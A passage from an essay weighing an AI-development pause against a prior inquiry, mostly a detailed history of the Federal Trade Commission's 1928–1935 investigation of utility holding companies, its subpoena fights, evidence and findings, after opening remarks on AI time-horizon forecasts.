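The seven-year row, which is close to the length of the utility inquiry, is not a forecast. Multiplying a 27-hour horizon by 10.6 million gives about 140,000 years of full-time work, and nobody can time a person on a task that long. The two rates also give seven-year results that differ by a factor of about 2,600. When METR (2026) reviewed its methods in March, none of its roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours. In January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. METR has since added longer tasks, but no set of tasks could show that the trend will last until 2033.

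Even over one year, a tenfold increase in time horizon does not mean that models have become ten times more capable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who had used time horizons in their own forecasts, admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon, if any, would be enough for a model to replace a company's programmers.

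Progress is also uneven. Developers can train models intensively on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but training them on other work is harder. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated time horizon, meaning the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be 18 or 19 months behind the estimates. Naam finds that real-work horizons are growing more slowly, so the lag may be longer. That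 would weaken the case for emergency limits, though models could still change greatly during a one-year inquiry.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2040

Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their most important source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself accounts for a speedup of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

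A forecast that moves so far in three months may reflect a real change or may be unstable. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and thinks it is too early to pause. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance that AI will rapidly accelerate its own development within three years at 10 to 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 percent. If the risk is the same in each of the three years, Erdil's estimate implies a chance of roughly 3 to 7 percent during a twelve-month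 inquiry. That may be low enough to justify waiting for evidence before imposing a pause, but at that rate a seven-year inquiry would be hard to defend.

The public cannot check the main evidence for the 2027 date. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions support the complaint that companies control the evidence, but they are a better argument for compulsory process than for a pause, because Anthropic already has the missing evidence.

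### Findings that would last

AI is progressing so quickly that developers would replace the models an inquiry studied before it published its final report. Its findings about what those models could do, or how often they failed a safety test, would be out of date, and a limit based on those findings could be obsolete when it took effect.

Findings about AI companies could stay relevant longer than findings about their models. Examiners might learn, for example, that a developer's staff usually noticed an incident within a day but that executives waited six weeks to tell anyone outside, or that managers earned bonuses for early releases while safety testers could not delay one. A better model would not change either fact. Similarly, the utility examiners studied service fees and securities, and a more efficient turbine would not have changed their findings.

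Corporate practice can change quickly too, especially if AI takes over much of the work. A finding that engineers review every change to a model's code might be out of date within months. Findings about incentives will probably outlast findings about procedures, although nobody has tested this on AI developers.

The argument from pace is therefore strongest against an inquiry that is long or focuses on capabilities. It is weaker against a short inquiry into conduct, but if Lifland and colleagues are right, a dangerous system could still arrive before the final report. Reliable evidence of companies' past conduct would do little to stop such a system.

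### Early rules also go out of date

Supporters of investigating first can answer that hasty rules also become outdated. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023. By July 2025 the Commission was planning an update, and France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold is risky. The Commission included a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

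Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass the old one within months. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, so the delay also shows the risk of legislating now and relying on officials to correct mistakes later. A threshold that is too low mostly means extra paperwork if it triggers a reporting duty, but it could stop harmless models if it triggers a ban or a licensing requirement.

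The European Parliament and Council did revise other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, two years after its adoption, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the law firm Steptoe, the amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which include some AI used in hiring and in regulated products, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave Brussels more time.

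An inquiry before the AI Act might have shown which duties companies would struggle to meet, but lawmakers in 2023 could not have learned from it how much compute an ordinary model would use in 2026. Even a rule based on a full record would therefore have needed regular revision.

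## How the Commission obtained its evidence

Where investigators get their facts largely determines how long an inquiry takes and how far lawmakers can rely on it. In the utility inquiry, the Commission got most of its facts from the companies' own books. Examining them was slow, and the Commission relied on the companies' consent more than its legal powers would suggest.

### From company ledgers to the Senate

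The accountants traced the growth of each company's assets and debts, the cost of issuing its securities, the source of its surplus and the fees that passed between parent and subsidiary. An engineer inspected the plants of operating companies and assessed their management. The staff also prepared a report for each group on the ties among its companies. According to the Federal Trade Commission's annual report for 1932, each of these reports listed the stockholders, directors and officers that the companies had in common, and looked at who held the proxy votes at company meetings. Another report gave the amounts of electricity and gas that crossed state lines. The Commission relied on the companies' returns for those figures, and some returns arrived late.

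The Commission chose to examine most of the large holding company groups and a few smaller ones. Within each group, it examined most of the main holding, management and service companies, plus a sample of operating companies. It estimated that the companies covered by this plan had produced more than 45 percent of the country's electricity in 1929. Because the Commission deliberately chose large groups, its evidence on small independent utilities is much weaker.

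Before each hearing, the staff checked the draft report for errors and misread facts. The examiner who had studied the company's books then testified, and the report went into the record as an exhibit. Company lawyers could object, cross-examine the examiner and offer their own testimony. The Commission occasionally called a company officer to testify on a specific point. The Federal Trade Commission wrote in 1935 that it sent the Senate the transcripts, reports and charts on the 15th of each month.

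This procedure produced stronger evidence about amounts than about motives. An examiner who had read a ledger could testify that a holding company had received a fee and how it had recorded the money, but usually could not say why an executive had agreed to the fee. Each company could also correct a wrong figure in public through cross-examination, so a figure that survived a hearing deserves more trust than an accusation in a Senate speech.

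The method did not work when a company kept examiners from seeing its books. In 1932 the Federal Trade Commission reported that its examiners had not gained access to the records of Insull, Son & Company or Insull Utility Investments, the first companies in Samuel Insull's group to go into receivership. Part 50 of the record contains reports on both, but the Commission got the material from the receivers' auditors, and only after the companies had failed.

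### The 1914 Act and its limits

The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 set out the Commission's investigating powers. Section 6 let it investigate the business and management of any corporation engaged in interstate commerce, except banks and common carriers such as railroads. Section 6(b) let it order companies to file special reports, under oath if it chose. Section 9 let its agents examine and copy "any documentary evidence" of a corporation under investigation, and let the Commission subpoena witnesses and documents.

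The penalties for individuals looked severe. A person who defied a subpoena faced a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Anyone who falsified company accounts or willfully refused to hand over documentary evidence faced up to three years in prison. Witnesses could not refuse to answer on the ground that they might incriminate themselves. In exchange, the government could not prosecute them over the matters they testified about, except for perjury. Companies risked much less. A company that failed to file a required report forfeited $100 a day, starting 30 days after the Commission notified it of the default, which came to $36,500 for a full year of penalties.

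The Commission had to ask a court to impose these penalties, and the company could argue there that the original demand was unlawful. By 1928, companies had several grounds for doing so.

The Supreme Court limited the Commission's access to company documents in *Federal Trade Commission v. American Tobacco Company* (1924). The Senate had ordered an inquiry into the tobacco trade, and the Commission demanded all the letters and telegrams that tobacco companies had exchanged with their wholesale customers during 1921. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that the Federal Trade Commission Act gave access to documents that were evidence, not to every document a company owned. The Commission needed some ground for believing that the papers it wanted were relevant. This condition is hard for a general inquiry to meet, since investigators often cannot say which papers matter until they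 have read them.

Twenty-two companies in coal, steel and related industries sued to stop the Commission from requiring monthly reports on their costs and output. Chief Justice Taft (1927), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Claire Furnace Co*, ruled that they had sued too early and could object if the Attorney General tried to enforce the demand. The ruling ended an injunction against the Commission but did not settle whether the Commission could require the reports. It also confirmed that the Commission depended on the Attorney General to enforce its demands for them.

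Flour millers made a third argument, that the Commission could not issue subpoenas until it had formally accused a company of unfair competition. A trial court in Washington agreed. That rule would have made subpoenas useless for a fact-finding inquiry. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit decided the appeal in February 1931, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Miller's National Federation* (1931). A court decision that year finally gave the Commission facts it had wanted for its bread and flour inquiry, carried out about six years earlier.

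### Electric Bond & Share's expense ledgers

The utility inquiry also led to a long court fight over what it cost Electric Bond & Share to serve the utilities in its group. The company charged them a percentage of their gross earnings as a blanket fee for nearly all its services, so nobody could tell from the fee alone whether the utilities were paying a fair price.

While the case was pending, a Commission accountant testified that the company had received $9,373,172 in 1927 for supervision, engineering, construction and financing, a profit of 105.4 percent over cost, according to Time. That implies a cost of about $4.56 million. The Commission evidently already had a figure for total costs, but it wanted the ledgers that showed what the company had spent. If, for example, a tenth of that $4.56 million had actually gone to the company's own stock dealings, serving the utilities would have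 cost about $4.1 million and the profit would have been about 128 percent.

The Commission subpoenaed several people at the company, including A. E. Smith, who is listed as comptroller and assistant secretary in a catalog entry for the Federal Trade Commission (1932). It wanted Smith to bring the operating expense ledgers and certain other papers. When the company refused, the Commission applied to the federal district court in New York. The company's lawyers included John W. Davis, the 1924 Democratic presidential candidate.

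In *Federal Trade Commission v. Smith*, District Judge Knox (1929) rejected the company's claim that the Commission had no subpoena power in an investigation under section 6, and held that witnesses had to attend and answer relevant questions. But Knox refused to enforce the subpoenas for the company's ledgers, because the ledgers covered its business within single states as well as its interstate business, and because the suggestion that it might have broken the antitrust laws rested on "hearsay or suspicion". Following the *American Tobacco* decision, Knox wrote that the Commission could not tell a company it merely suspected to "stand and deliver" its papers. A later demand for particular books might succeed if the Commission first showed that the demand was reasonable.

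Knox also reasoned that the Commission could not expect the access to company accounts that the railroads' regulator had, because Congress had not yet regulated interstate electricity as it regulated railroads. The Senate had ordered the inquiry partly to find out whether the industry needed new laws, but under Knox's reasoning the absence of those laws was a reason to deny the Commission access to the companies' accounts.

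The ruling assumed, without deciding, that Electric Bond & Share took part in interstate commerce. If it did not, the Commission had no authority over it. The court sent this question to a master, someone a court appoints to take evidence and report on it.

| Date | Step in the case |
|---|---|
| 1929 | Knox refuses to enforce the ledger subpoenas but requires witnesses to answer questions |
| January 7, 1930 | The master's appointment |
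| October 28, 1931 | The two sides sign an agreed statement of facts |
| January 21, 1932 | Lawyers argue the case |
| August 19, 1932 | Knox issues the second ruling |

The second ruling came more than 31 months after H. Snowden Marshall's appointment as master. Marshall died without making a report, and the two sides then agreed on the facts, almost 22 months after his appointment. The briefs took another three months, and Knox took seven more to decide.

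According to the agreed facts, the company controlled four holding companies while owning only 13 to 22 percent of the shares in each. The holding companies had no offices of their own and used the company's staff in New York. They controlled 68 operating companies, about a quarter of which sold some of their product across state lines.

Knox (1932), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Smith*, concluded that giving legal, engineering or financial advice was not interstate commerce, but that buying equipment was. Electric Bond & Share had promised General Electric to "cause to be purchased" the apparatus that its group needed. In 1926 and 1927 a subsidiary bought more than $5 million of apparatus for the operating companies and about $23 million of construction supplies, and most of it crossed state lines. Knox also relied on the Supreme Court's *Attleboro* decision, which had barred states from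 setting prices for interstate power. That decision supported the Commission's case because the fees for these services were part of the cost of interstate power, which only Congress could regulate.

The company replied that its business within each state was still off limits. Knox might have accepted this if the company had charged separately for purchasing. But one percentage fee covered nearly all its services, so nobody could judge the charge for the interstate ones without knowing the cost of the others. The Commission could therefore ask about all of them.

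The final order required the individual witnesses to answer all questions about the cost of these services. It did not require anyone to produce the ledgers, because Knox refused to revive subpoenas that had already failed. The Commission therefore could not use the order to check the witnesses' answers against the books.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Electric Bond and Share Co., Natural Gas Pipeline Company of America* (1934), part 62 of the record, nevertheless reported the company's operating expenses and cost of service. It is unclear how the examiners obtained the figures. They may have used answers given under the 1932 order, or the company may have opened its ledgers after losing the argument over jurisdiction. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the second ruling made the report possible. The source of the figures matters to anyone relying on part 62, because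 a ledger read by an examiner is better evidence than an officer's account of it.

After 1929 the Commission knew that a federal judge in New York, where several of the holding companies had their headquarters, would not enforce a broad demand for account books, but it still examined the books of hundreds of companies. Most of them probably let the examiners in because refusing publicly would have looked bad, or because they expected to lose eventually, rather than because a court had ordered it. The Commission was uneasy about its own powers, and in 1932, for the fourth year in a row, it asked Congress to amend the 1914 Act to confirm that it could investigate on behalf of lawmakers and that section 9 applied when it did.

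### Why the inquiry lasted until the end of 1935

The litigation was not the main reason the inquiry took so long. It held up work on Electric Bond & Share, particularly on the exact cost of its services, but other work on the group continued, and the Commission held hearings on six of its operating companies in March and June 1932. The second ruling came more than two years before the final report on the electric industry, and part 62 was also in print by then. Even if the company had opened its ledgers in 1929, the inquiry would probably have ended at about the same time.

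The field audits took much longer. The Commission worked on the North American Company for a year before its hearings began. Associated Gas & Electric controlled close to 180 operating companies in 1929, and many examinations also had to cover the earlier companies that a utility had absorbed. In the year to June 1932, the Commission held hearings on companies in five groups and did field work on six, with Associated Gas & Electric included in both. Its list of reports from 1935 names about 25 groups. At five or six groups a year, those would take four or five years, and that estimate is probably low because the hearings on a large group could stretch over several years.

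In 1932 the Commission still planned to finish all the field work by June 1933. It then lost a large part of its money and staff:

| | Year to June 1932 | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Funds available to the whole Commission | $1,838,097 | $1,396,719 |
| Employees of the whole Commission | 511 | 427 |

These figures cover everything the agency did. In the year to June 1932 it was running seven general business investigations, including the utility inquiry, alongside its ordinary cases against unfair competition, so the inquiry must have cost well below $1.8 million a year. The whole agency's budget was only about a fifth of what Electric Bond & Share had collected in service fees in 1927. The cuts hit the inquiry hard, because most of the 84 people who lost their jobs or went on furlough were temporary employees working on utilities and chain stores.

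The staff who remained also had other assignments. The economic division, which ran the financial side of the utility inquiry, was also comparing chain stores with independent shops, using about 1.2 million retail prices from some 6,000 stores. In the year to June 1934, according to the Federal Trade Commission, it took on four new inquiries, into corporate salaries, the steel industry's code of competition, gasoline prices and milk. The National Recovery Administration, the New Deal agency that oversaw such codes, referred 100 cases to the Commission that year and 336 the next. Lawyers probably handled most of these cases, so the accountants may have lost less time to them than one would expect from their number. The new securities work and the textile study affected the accountants more directly.

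The recommendations on electric holding companies reached the Senate in January 1935, about 19 months after the field work was due to end. Staff cuts and other duties could explain much of that gap, though the Commission would have needed some of the time anyway to write its summary reports. It is impossible to say how much of the delay each caused.

The Commission spent most of the final year on natural gas, which Congress had added to the inquiry in 1934. It counted 159 companies examined by June 1935 and 377 when the inquiry ended six months later. Some of the increase may come from a change in how it counted, but the late hearings dealt mostly with gas companies. The staff also wanted to continue collecting data on interstate power. In 1932 they had figures for 1929 and 1930 and wanted another round for 1932 to see the trend. Resolution 83 had set no closing date that would have forced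 them to choose what to examine.

### A faster inquiry into textiles

On September 26, 1934, President Roosevelt ordered the Commission to study labor costs, profits and investment in the textile industry, and to give the study priority over its other investigations. There was a national textile strike that month, and the government wanted to know how higher wages would affect the mills.

The Commission sent a questionnaire to about 2,600 companies because it decided it had too little time, money and staff to audit them. It took their names from trade associations, the industry's code authorities and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Companies had to report their spindles and looms, balance sheets, income, expenses and inventories for four periods between January 1933 and August 1934. They answered under oath, and the 1914 Act set fines and prison terms for willful false statements.

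More than 2,300 companies replied. The Commission calculated that the replies covered over 90 percent of the spindles and looms in cotton and wool, and about two-thirds of those in silk and rayon. It closed its tables for the preliminary report on November 24, 59 days after the order, with usable data for all four periods from 765 companies. It published the first part of that report at the end of December.

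Cooperation helped the textile study a great deal. The trade associations favored it, and the Commission thought their support had encouraged companies to answer. The utility holding companies had opposed an investigation from the start, and Electric Bond & Share fought for years over a single set of ledgers. If the textile mills had resisted in the same way, the Commission might have spent the autumn of 1934 in court. An AI inquiry that gave six to nine companies 60 days to return sworn answers would have far fewer replies to collect, but it could not count on the companies' cooperation.

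Because the Commission worked quickly, its first report covered only 765 companies, fewer than a third of those on the list. These were the companies that had replied in time with complete figures, so they may have kept better accounts, and perhaps made better profits, than the rest. Later reports covered 1,059 companies for the whole of 1933 and 1934, and 1,188 for the first half of 1935. Those reports took much longer, and the study was still going in the middle of 1936.

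The larger drawback was that nobody checked the answers against the books. An oath discourages lying, but it does not correct an honest mistake or reveal that a company's accounts are misleading. Suppose a utility had built a plant for $10 million and later raised its value in the ledger to $15 million, an increase above cost known as a write-up. An officer who copied the $15 million onto a sworn balance sheet would be reporting the company's books accurately. To find the original cost, an examiner would have to search older ledgers, quite possibly those of a company that no longer existed.

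A questionnaire also cannot obtain figures that companies do not keep. Most textile mills made more than one kind of product and could not easily divide their costs among them. The Commission therefore did not ask for the cost or selling price of each type of goods, and its report for the first half of 1935 gave unit costs for only a limited number of companies. Electric Bond & Share similarly charged one blanket fee for many services. A form asking for the company's total income and expenses would have shown whether it made a profit, but not what it cost to provide the services the utilities were paying for.

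## What the record proved and what it left unproved

The Commission's examiners could prove what a company had paid for something, how it had entered the payment in its books and whose shares it owned. They had far less evidence of what would have happened without a holding company, such as what customers would have paid for power. The record therefore has strong evidence on write-ups, service fees, pyramided control and the industry's publicity campaign, but much weaker evidence on consumers' rates, total losses and the cost of capital.

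### Write-ups on the companies' books

Part 72-A of the record is the Commission's 882-page summary of the companies' economics and finances. *Economic Aspects of the Federal Government's Power Program* (Jenness, 1938) gives the Commission's estimates of the share of the companies' capital assets that consisted of write-ups and other inflation. The right-hand column below restates each share as an increase over the assets' value without that inflation.

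| Type of company | Inflation as a share of stated capital assets | Increase over the remaining value |
|---|---|---|
| Holding companies | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Subholding companies | 16.5% | 19.8% |
| Operating companies | 22.1% | 28.4% |

The inflation of asset values was greatest in the operating companies, whose plant values state commissions considered when they set rates. Some of it arose when one company in a group built a plant for another at a profit and the buyer recorded that profit as part of the plant's value. Companies also inflated values by revaluing securities they already held or by using appraisals that counted future earnings as a present asset.

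In 1929 three companies with a combined book value of $147.5 million merged to form the Niagara Hudson Power Corporation, which put the value at $230.3 million, an increase of 56 percent. Examiners could establish an increase like this by comparing the accounts before and after the merger.

Another of Jenness's examples is less convincing. Standard Gas & Electric paid $8,147,526 in cash for shares in the Wisconsin Valley Electric Company with a book value of $1,909,364. A buyer may pay four times book value because it expects large profits, and if the seller was outside the group, the money really was spent. Examiners could not determine from the ledger whether the extra $6.2 million belonged in a utility's plant account, because that depends on accounting rules.

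### Service fees and control

The Federal Trade Commission reported that holding companies' profits on services had "in some instances" ranged from 50 percent to over 300 percent of cost. At 50 percent, a utility paid $1.50 for a service that cost $1 to provide, and at 300 percent it paid $4. Time reported a 105.4 percent profit for Electric Bond & Share in 1927, which means that about 51 cents of every dollar in fees was profit.

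*Statement of Ganson Purcell* (1946), testimony to Congress by the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, adds Electric Bond & Share's own estimate of its profit on service fees. By 1939 one of its utilities, Pennsylvania Power & Light, had paid the company and its service subsidiaries about $11 million in these fees. Electric Bond & Share estimated its profit on them at $4.3 million, about 64 percent over cost.

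These figures are good evidence that the fees were profitable, but they do not give an average for the industry, because "in some instances" could mean a few bad cases or many. They also do not show whether the utilities overpaid. To find out, the Commission would have needed to know what independent engineering or management firms charged for the same work.

Evidence of pyramided control was easier to collect, since share registers and lists of directors are hard to dispute. According to Jenness, the Commission found that holding companies controlled 65 percent of the private electric business in 1924 and, in its 1932 survey, 78 percent of all electricity generated. The two percentages measure slightly different things, so they are only a rough guide to the trend.

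J. P. Morgan & Co. and others had organized the United Corporation, a holding company for other holding companies. This left the bankers "in practical control of a network of utilities" from the Great Lakes to the Gulf of Mexico, with one important break, according to part 72-A, as quoted by Purcell. *Organizational Form and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2015) reports that Electric Bond & Share had more than 150 subsidiaries in 16 states, arranged in at least seven layers.

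Applying the term "practical control" still involves some judgment. Electric Bond & Share held only minority stakes in some of its holding companies, so the Commission had to infer control partly from the fact that Electric Bond & Share managed their affairs.

The Commission's lawyers also surveyed state law. Jenness reports that 28 states and three territories had passed statutes allowing one corporation to own stock in another, and that 25 of these 31 jurisdictions had no control over the holding companies they allowed. This is among the firmest findings in the record, since anyone could check it against the statutes.

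### The publicity campaign

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whose work DeSmog (2023) describes, say that the National Electric Light Association represented more than 500 of the largest private utilities, which accounted for over 90 percent of the country's electricity output. Time described Samuel Insull as controlling the association and singled out its propaganda in schools and colleges. The Federal Trade Commission (1934) devoted a separate summary volume, part 71-A, to the industry's efforts to influence public opinion.

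According to the Federal Trade Commission, the evidence for this phase came largely from the trade associations and their state committees. Material from the campaigners' own organizations makes it hard to deny that they ran a campaign. The Commission covered spending by individual companies in its reports on those companies, so anyone who wants a total for the industry also has to search the financial volumes.

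Some accusations went beyond publicity. Time reported accusations that utility corporations had bribed teachers and changed textbooks so that students would grow up to favor private ownership. The National Education Association, which represented teachers, appointed a committee to investigate.

It is much harder to say how many people the campaign persuaded. Examiners could find an invoice for pamphlets, but they could not tell whether a voter who opposed a city-owned power plant would have done so without the campaign.

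### A write-up in Pennsylvania

Purcell's testimony includes an unusually complete account of one write-up. In 1927 Electric Bond & Share was reorganizing its Pennsylvania properties into a larger operating company. One of its financial experts drew up a plan, and a company lawyer, who later became the group's president, reviewed it in a memorandum.

The state commission had to approve the transfer of utility properties. One part of the plan used a merger to raise a plant account from $25 million to $61 million, and the lawyer thought the commission would reject that part if it were presented alone. The lawyer therefore recommended "scrambling all these reorganizations together" so that the commission would understand the result but "not how the result was reached".

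The plan's author answered in the margin that the draft was simple because it was for "home consumption only", and asked whether scrambling was not "just a matter of presentation". According to another note, the state commission was unlikely to see the original costs because they were all on the books of Lehigh, a Delaware holding company that kept its books in New York.

Ledgers rarely contain such direct evidence of motive. The lawyer also feared that a careless presentation might "start an investigation into our whole rate and financial structure" in Pennsylvania. The company evidently thought a state inquiry could do it real harm.

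However, this memorandum was probably not part of the Federal Trade Commission's record. Purcell says it is in the public records of "the Commission", which in the testimony normally means the Securities and Exchange Commission; the Federal Trade Commission is referred to by its full name. The latter's 1935 list of its company reports has no entry for Pennsylvania Power & Light or for Lehigh. A copy could still be among the thousands of exhibits, but until someone finds it there, the memorandum is evidence about the industry and not a finding of the inquiry.

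The reorganization added about $85 million to the Pennsylvania company's plant account. Later studies by the Federal Power Commission, a permanent regulator, found that only $37 million of this was original cost, meaning what the plant cost when someone first built or bought it to serve the public. Purcell breaks down the rest:

| Part of the $85 million | Amount |
|---|---|
| Original cost of the utility assets | $37 million |
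| Write-ups, and profits taken by companies in the group | about $18 million |
| Costs the group incurred in acquiring the properties | about $17.5 million |
| Discount and expense on debt | about $12.7 million |

The holding companies took $13 million in immediate profit, of which Electric Bond & Share received $4.3 million. If the $18 million in the table includes the $13 million, as Purcell's wording suggests, about $5 million was write-ups in the narrow sense.

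The other $30 million went to real expenses, although none of it bought generators or power lines. The group had spent $17.5 million to acquire the properties. The remaining $12.7 million covered the cost of borrowing, including the gap between the face value of bonds and the smaller sum that investors paid for them. A strict regulator would remove the whole $48 million from the plant account, while a sympathetic one might remove only the $18 million that arose inside the group.

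The choice could affect customers a great deal. If the state allowed a 7 percent return on the whole plant account, the full $48 million would cost them about $3.4 million a year, and the $18 million alone about $1.3 million. Purcell does not show that they paid either amount. Purcell first says the company "no doubt" hoped the increase would enter its rate base, the value on which a state allows a return, but later in the same paragraph treats it as having done so. But a state commission could set rates on a lower value than the one in the company's books.

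The increase could hurt investors even if rates stayed the same. The operating company paid for the $85 million by selling bonds, debentures and preferred stock to the public. Electric Bond & Share recovered its entire investment and kept control through the common stock. At 5 percent, the securities that financed the $48 million would have required $2.4 million a year in interest and preferred dividends, whatever the plant was worth.

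The company took until the end of 1945 to correct its accounts. It removed the $12.7 million of financing costs in 1939, before asking the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve a refinancing. On December 31, 1945, under an order from the Federal Power Commission, it removed another $26.2 million and arranged to write off $25.9 million more over time. The 1945 sums together exceed what was left of the $48 million, so the order must have covered other assets too.

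The correction came 18 years after the memorandum and ten years after the Federal Trade Commission closed its inquiry. It required a regulator that could trace original costs and order the company to change its books, whereas the Commission's only power in the inquiry was to report what it found.

Purcell was defending the 1935 Act against amendments the industry wanted, and had good reason to choose a striking case. The accounting figures are still persuasive because the company changed its books to match them, but they come from one reorganization in one state and cannot show how common such schemes were.

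### Rates, losses and the companies left out

The Commission favored large groups, so its sample was not random. By June 1935 it had examined 96 operating companies, which it called "typical". The groups it studied were important in themselves because their subsidiaries generated 52.3 percent of privately supplied electricity in 1932, according to Jenness. But about 1,600 generating companies remained after the mergers of the 1920s, by Pérez-González's count, and examiners never visited most of them.

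Because the Commission chose which companies to examine, its averages may not hold for the rest of the industry. Suppose the operating companies it examined owned 40 percent of the industry's plant. If the other 60 percent had no write-ups, the industry average would be 8.8 percent, not 22.1 percent. The unexamined companies probably had some write-ups, but nobody can tell from the sample whether they had more or fewer than the companies the Commission examined.

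The effect on consumers' rates is even less certain. A holding company could charge a utility far more than its services cost and still add little to a household's bill. Suppose a utility had revenue of $10 million a year and paid a holding company 2 percent of that, or $200,000, for services that cost $100,000 to provide. If the holding company charged only what the services cost, customers' bills would fall by only 1 percent.

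Jenness reproduces census figures for output and revenue that allow a rough check on prices. Revenue per unit of electricity generated fell by about 25 percent between 1902 and 1922, but by only about 2 percent between 1922 and 1932. Pérez-González notes that 41 of the 57 holding companies operating in 1935 had received their charters between 1922 and 1932, so prices fell more slowly in the decade when holding companies spread fastest. This is suggestive at best, because the figures are not adjusted for inflation and combine sales to households with sales to factories, which paid less for power.

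The Commission was cautious about rates. According to Jenness, it concluded that many companies had not even tried to design an ideal rate schedule, but that setting sound rates would require much more analysis and better accounting records. After seven years of work, it could describe how customers paid for write-ups and fees, but not how much they had paid.

The inquiry also could not establish total losses. Purcell quotes Part 73-A, the volume on law and recommendations, as saying that the companies' practices had taken "sums beyond calculation" from customers and investors. Adding up individual cases would not have produced a reliable total. If a holding company overcharged a utility by $1 million, the money might have come from customers through higher rates or from shareholders through lower dividends, and counting $1 million for each group would double the loss. The Depression also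 caused some of the losses, including part of those at the 53 holding companies that, by Purcell's count, failed between 1929 and 1936.

The same passage in part 73-A describes many of the practices as fraud, deceit and oppression. The Commission said it chose these words to express an ethical judgment. No court had tried the companies on that evidence, and many of the practices were legal at the time.

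The record also leaves open whether holding companies lowered the cost of capital. Jenness lists cheaper borrowing among the advantages that the Commission set out. To measure the saving, the Commission would have had to compare the interest paid by similar utilities with and without a holding company, then subtract what the holding company charged. If a holding company's backing reduced the interest on $50 million of bonds from 6 percent to 5.5 percent, for example, the utility would save $250,000 a year. Overpaying the holding company for services by that amount or more would cancel the benefit.

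### The industry's defense

The industry could point out that electricity output in 1932 was almost 32 times what it had been in 1902. Much of the increase came from the large plants and long transmission lines that holding companies helped to finance. The holding companies also claimed to offer better management, purchasing and finance.

Companies could also defend write-ups. Construction prices had risen sharply during and after the First World War, and in the 1920s the courts required state commissions to consider what a utility's property was currently worth as well as what it had cost. A company that raised the recorded value of a plant built in 1910 might therefore have been following the legal standard. This is a fair defense of an honest appraisal, but not of profits that a group made by selling to itself or of a plan to hide the original cost from a regulator.

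The Commission accepted some of the claimed benefits of holding companies and disputed others. It said that some independent companies, particularly larger ones, did well without a holding company, and that these included both private and city-owned companies. It also said that holding companies had bought utilities that were obviously large enough to hire their own experts. In its opinion, holding companies had so far done the public more harm than good.

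This reply works well for large utilities, but the industry's claim was strongest for small ones, and a successful independent company in a big city is weak evidence about a town with one generator. The Commission also called its overall verdict an opinion. It had no common measure for weighing better engineering against inflated accounts.

Later data give the industry some support. Pérez-González compared independent utilities with those in holding company groups in 1937 and 1939, before the government began breaking up the groups. Utilities in groups produced 25 percent more output from the same inputs, lost 16 percent less energy and charged 23 percent lower prices. Their ratio of debt to assets was also 9.7 percentage points higher, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because their parent companies preferred debt.

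Those comparisons do not prove that holding companies caused the difference, since they may have bought utilities that were already more productive. The data also begin after the Commission's hearings and the 1935 Act, which could have changed how the companies behaved. Utilities with four or more layers of holding companies above them were no more productive than independent ones, which supports the Commission's criticism of elaborate pyramids more than its criticism of holding companies in general.

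### Share prices before the 1935 Act

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 gave economists a way to test the Commission's claim that holding companies were draining their subsidiaries. If the claim was true, investors who owned shares in a subsidiary should have welcomed a law that would separate it from its parent.

Mahoney (2012), in *The Public Utility Pyramids*, looked at share prices around the main events in the bill's passage through Congress. When the bill became more likely to pass, shares in the top holding companies fell, as one would expect, but so did shares in their subsidiaries, and both rose when it became less likely to pass. Mahoney concludes that a subsidiary's public shareholders had benefited from having a controlling shareholder.

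This seriously challenges the idea that holding companies mainly robbed their subsidiaries' other shareholders. The method has the advantage of relying on the judgment of investors, who were risking their own money and so had more reason than a senator or a utility executive to judge the companies accurately.

Mahoney's test also has limits. It could include a subsidiary only if the public could trade its shares, but holding companies owned the common stock of most of the operating industry. Investors may also have feared other parts of the Act, such as federal supervision of new securities, or a rushed sale of properties during a depression. Above all, a share price reflects what shareholders expect to receive, so Mahoney's results cannot show whether customers were better off.

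### Utilities that became independent

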